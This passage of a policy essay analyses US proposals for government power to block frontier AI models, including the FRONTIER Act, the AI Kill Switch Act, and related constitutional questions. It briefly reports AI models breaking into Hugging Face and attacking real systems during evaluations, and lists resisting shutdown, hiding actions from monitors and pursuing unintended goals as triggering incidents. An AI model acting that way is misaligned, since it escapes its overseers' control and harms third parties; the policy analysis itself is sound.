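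In a legislative framework released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) lists four violations that could justify action:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- An assessment found that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards.

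Only the last of these requires evidence of danger. An agency could stop a developer from releasing further models because an evaluator had three days for a job that needed three weeks, even if the evaluator found nothing alarming.

Anthropic also lists limits on the agency that lawmakers could adopt. One would require it to ask a court for each remedy, perhaps with a provisional block in emergencies. Another would forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk. That limit would protect developers from hostile officials, but the agency could do nothing about a danger that only CAISI had found.

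Sexton (2026) goes further in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, and would keep every frontier model from the public until a reviewer had judged it safe. The reviewer could be CAISI or a private auditor licensed by the government. CAISI could use classified intelligence more easily, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. Private auditors would be less exposed to political pressure, but the developers would pay them. Sexton wants any block to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

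The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, Congress could override a block only by passing a new law, which the president could veto. A president could therefore keep a block in place unless two-thirds of both houses voted to overturn it. A block that expired unless Congress renewed it would avoid this problem.

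### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage. The bill defines an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the Secretary could act on a present risk even if the disaster itself were not close.

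The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. Before that, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis, and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Nobody gave Anthropic such conditions in June.

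A developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though the bill does not define "adequate". The developer could then ask the federal district court in Washington to set aside a final order as arbitrary or unlawful.

No court could review a provisional order before then, except to hear a claim that the section, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. The block on Fable lasted eighteen days. Under this bill, a Commerce Secretary could impose a similar block and lift it before any judge could examine the evidence. A developer that thought an order was punishing it for its political views might not fit the exception, because it would be challenging the order rather than the statute.

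The bill would also restrain officials by making these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an export order issued on that ground. Officials might reply that their real concern was foreign spies, the concern Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote about in June. The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, but a court would still have to determine the officials' reasons.

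The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor, which would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But Sexton points out that nobody would have to decide before a launch whether to block it. Inadequate testing alone is not a ground for an emergency order. If a developer broke the bill's audit rules and nobody had found a danger, the government could seek fines of up to $1 million a day but could not stop the release.

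### Bills that wait for an incident or a refusal

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts it as an incident if a model has resisted a lawful shutdown, hidden its actions from a monitoring system or pursued a goal its developer did not intend, even if no one is hurt.

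But an incident must already have occurred, and it must have occurred outside "structured testing". That exclusion could be a serious gap, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The company could argue that the break-in was part of a test, and officials could argue that the test ended when the models escaped.

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which is a faster route to a judge than the FRONTIER Act offers. However, the order would have no expiry date.

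An older bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, focuses on developers that withhold information. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department within 90 days and fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that developers would have to take part and hand over code, weights and training data on request, and could not deploy a model unless they did. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says the department would get no formal power to regulate the models, though it expects the scheme to become regulation in practice. A developer that handed over alarming results could therefore apparently still release its model.

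| Proposal | What triggers a block | Who decides | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Poor or missing testing, or an assessment that finds serious danger | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Until the developer corrects the violation | A court, quickly |
| Third Way | A failed review before release | CAISI or licensed auditors | A limited time | Not specified |
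| Center for American Progress | Not specified | The president | A limited time | Courts, and perhaps Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The Commerce Department, then a court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident | The Homeland Security Secretary | No set limit | Homeland Security, and an appeals court |

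Congress has passed none of these bills. LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

The proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two that appeared in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers could release advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, as would a revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced much of what California,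 New York and Illinois had passed.

### Would approval take too long?

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Daniel Castro notes that developers often produce a model in only months, while safety reviews for a new aircraft take five to nine years. Even a review a tenth as long would keep many models off the market until rivals had overtaken them. In the meantime, users would go without the benefits, and security teams would go without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

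The aircraft figure exaggerates the likely delay, since manufacturers spend much of that time on their own design work and flight tests. The government's review of GPT-5.6 delayed the public launch by only thirteen days. But many officials were working on one famous model, and a permanent office with a dozen models to review could easily develop a queue. Sexton would give defenders of critical infrastructure access first. This would help a power company on the list, but not a small business that had been overlooked.

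A deadline would help more. If the agency had not given written reasons for a block within, say, 30 days, the developer could release the model. Officials might run out of time to block some dangerous models, so the law could allow one short extension for a stated reason.

### Could officials recognise a dangerous model?

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the system used to approve medicines is a poor fit for AI, because a drug's chemistry is fixed while a model can respond to a nearly infinite range of requests. Since a model's own developers cannot reliably predict when it will state something false, Lyons doubts that a government programme could certify it as safe, and fears that a certificate would give people a false sense of security.

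This is a good objection to certificates but a weaker one to a power to block, because officials can see that a model has broken into a company's network without understanding everything it might do.

Lyons would rather rely on developers' reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He notes that Anthropic held back its first Mythos model without any government order. But one company's restraint is weak evidence that its competitors would do the same, and Lyons was writing in May, before several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during tests. Lawsuits can make developers more careful, but only if victims can trace the harm to a model and the developer can afford to pay, and no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic. Congress could also give regulators a power to block while still allowing lawsuits, and Anthropic's framework would let people sue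 developers that had complied with the rules.

The shortage of experts is harder to answer. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and says it needs at least $100 million. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The forum post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the Act does little to set up the office that would carry it out.

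If Congress required approval for every frontier model now, the agency would probably either build a backlog or approve models it had barely tested. An emergency power would need fewer staff because officials would use it rarely, though somebody would still have to spot the danger.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Lyons notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford compliance much more easily than a start-up can, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Amodei of trying to lock in his company's dominance.

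Size thresholds can protect small companies. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so a start-up with ten employees would pay nothing to comply. But a growing company would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor, and by then the companies already covered would have had years to influence the rules.

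Thresholds can also miss dangerous developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual audit applies only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded lab that sells nothing would be exempt from the audit, but it could still be subject to an emergency order.

Private auditors might be lenient to keep their clients. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. This would work only if there were enough good evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that the profession is not yet mature.

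### Would politicians punish their enemies?

Castro asks what would have happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects officials to punish companies they dislike, and thinks the danger is greater with AI because it can produce expressive content.

The June order makes this fear reasonable, but it also shows that officials can take a company's models offline without a new statute. Cato considers formal pre-approval deeply flawed, but thinks the current informal system may be worse because officials need not publish their reasons or allow an appeal. It therefore wants Congress to pass a statute limited to significant risks.

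So the worry about politics is mainly a reason to give officials less discretion. It becomes a reason to oppose any new statute that would leave all their old powers in place, because officials could then choose whichever power had the fewest safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's clause ruling out other routes is therefore one of its most useful protections, though officials might try to evade it.

### Models that Washington cannot block

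Castro's last objection is that other countries will go on producing frontier models and anyone can download the ones with published weights. The rules would burden American companies, while determined criminals would use other models. He compares this to restricting encryption in mainstream American products.

This argument is strong against long blocks but much weaker against a one-month block, because AISI estimates that open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones.

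American law can also stop an American developer from publishing weights. A FRONTIER Act order could do this, but Rep. Ted Lieu said in an article on his office's website that the Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem". Regulators could not use either bill to recall a Chinese model.

### Testing without a veto

Some people would have the government test models early but leave the release decision to the developer. Castro wants more money for CAISI and more partnerships with developers, without requiring developers to get permission before a release. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, provides for an evaluator that cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

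This would correct many honest mistakes, since a developer that learns of a serious flaw will usually want to fix it. A written warning could also influence a reluctant developer, because if it released the model anyway and someone was hurt, the victim's lawyers would show the warning to the jury. Warnings work best if the agency has to put them in writing and a court can obtain them later.

But a developer racing a competitor might accept that risk, and one with little money might have nothing to lose from a lawsuit. Advice also carries an implied threat if the same government can follow it with an export order. An advisory system would therefore need limits on officials' other powers almost as much as a licensing system would.

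### Is a model speech?

Castro compares AI models to publishing and says the United States has long rejected government pre-approval of speech. Lawyers call such pre-approval a prior restraint because it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts almost never allow it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security. If courts treated releasing a model like publishing a newspaper, doubts about its safety testing would fall far short of justifying a block.

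A model's answers look the most like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. A developer might claim them as its own expression because it trained the model to answer in a certain way, and users might claim a right to receive them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, said she was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, but she let the company, Character.AI, rely on its users' rights.

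For model weights, the closest precedents concern encryption programs, which the government used to control as if they were weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, and that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and little supervision by judges. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it did, so the ruling can at most persuade other courts and does not bind them.

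Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing the code without a licence, but required one for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but added that code also performs functions, which the government may have good reasons to regulate. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

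Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer thinks. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which resembles the scientific exchange that the Bernstein panel protected. A developer that publishes its weights may therefore have a better speech claim than one that keeps them secret and sells access, even though published weights are the release regulators most need to stop in advance.

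### Function and content

In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was partly speech, but the law targeted its ability to unlock a disc, not any information it conveyed to a human reader. A rule against releasing a model that can break into a defended network without help would be similar, because it would apply regardless of any political views in the model's output.

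This distinction largely determines how much doubt a court would tolerate. A law that restricts speech because of its content must normally pass a very demanding test called strict scrutiny. California's ban on selling violent video games to children failed that test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but the Supreme Court found them inconclusive and held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

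If a law regulates what a product does and affects speech only incidentally, the government must show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Reasonable predictions can be enough to show this. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app to collect Americans' data, but the justices accepted Congress's judgement about the risk. They assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech.

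A block over hacking would be easier to defend than one over biology, because attacking a network is conduct, whereas explaining how to grow a virus is giving someone information. To defend a block over biology, the government could still cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills. It could also argue that a model that corrects a novice's mistakes for weeks is more like an accomplice than a textbook.

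The government would have a much weaker case for blocking a model if the instructions it could give were already publicly available. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by excluding information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook to show that information is excluded, but perhaps not a rival's chatbot.

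Officials could not lawfully use any version of the power to punish opinions. If an official blocked a model for producing criticism of the President, the official could not save the order by citing the model's hacking ability once a court found that reason to be a pretext.

### Lessons from a film censor

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set conditions for film censorship. The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. Any restraint before the judge rules must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly.

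The FRONTIER Act would fail this test if the test applied. The developer, not the government, would have to sue, and might have to wait 45 days first. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system which ignores the content of speech does not need all of these safeguards. Chicago could require a permit for a large rally in a park, as long as officials followed clear standards and a court could review their decisions. A law about models' hacking skills would probably fall under this more lenient rule, but Congress would be taking a risk by relying on it.

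Due process also matters, even if a model is not speech. In an emergency, officials may act first and hold a hearing later. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately, noting that the owner could request temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Forty-five days is long by comparison, especially for a product that competitors may overtake in months. Congress could make the FRONTIER Act considerably safer from a due process challenge by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or two. By then, the Secretary would need to show only enough evidence to keep the model offline until the hearing.

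### Clear authority from Congress

An agency that tried to create a licensing system under an old statute would face another obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not use a little-noticed part of the Clean Air Act to make power companies shift from coal to other sources. An agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to "clear congressional authorization". This rule could well apply to an agency that claimed the power to decide which frontier models Americans may use.

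The government would not need to argue that judges should be more flexible about national security if a statute explicitly allowed the Secretary to suspend a frontier model, as the FRONTIER Act does. Officials who want a dependable power therefore have as much reason as developers to prefer a new law to another creative use of export controls.

### Where the two sides agree

Supporters and opponents of a power to block disagree about whether Congress should create one, but their arguments support many of the same limits:

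- **Written reasons.** The agency should state the danger, the evidence and what would end the block. It could keep sensitive details in a confidential annex that the developer and the judge can read.
- **A time limit.** The block should expire unless officials make a new finding on current evidence, because a rival's release or a better filter may have changed the risk.
- **Fast review by a judge.** This should begin during a provisional order, when a mistaken block does much of its damage.
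- **A narrow list of risks.** Officials should be able to act over hacking or biological weapons, for example, but not over a model's politics.
- **Equal treatment.** If two models have the same abilities and similar safeguards, the agency should have to explain why it blocked only one.
- **No way around the statute.** Officials should not be able to avoid these limits by using export controls or threatening a company's contracts.

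There is still disagreement about who should make the decision. A cabinet secretary can act quickly and answers to an elected president, but critics expect that political tie to lead to favouritism. A court is more independent but slower, and few judges can interpret a test of a model's hacking ability without help. Another dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws. Developers would prefer one set of rules, but states may not want to give up their own laws for a federal power that an administration friendly to developers might never use.

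The hardest dispute is over the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act would require the developer to get approval, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to justify a block. Supporters of requiring approval can argue that the developer built the model and has the records, while opponents can argue that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe.

Congress could divide the burden of proof. The developer would have to prove that it had run specified tests and given an independent evaluator enough time and access. If it proved this, the agency would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Officials could then act on missing or inadequate tests without asking developers for an impossible guarantee that their models are safe. The law would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment, because whether a company ran a test has nothing to do with what its model says. But if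 the tests were thorough and experts disagreed about the results, the agency would lose, and some dangerous models would probably reach the public.
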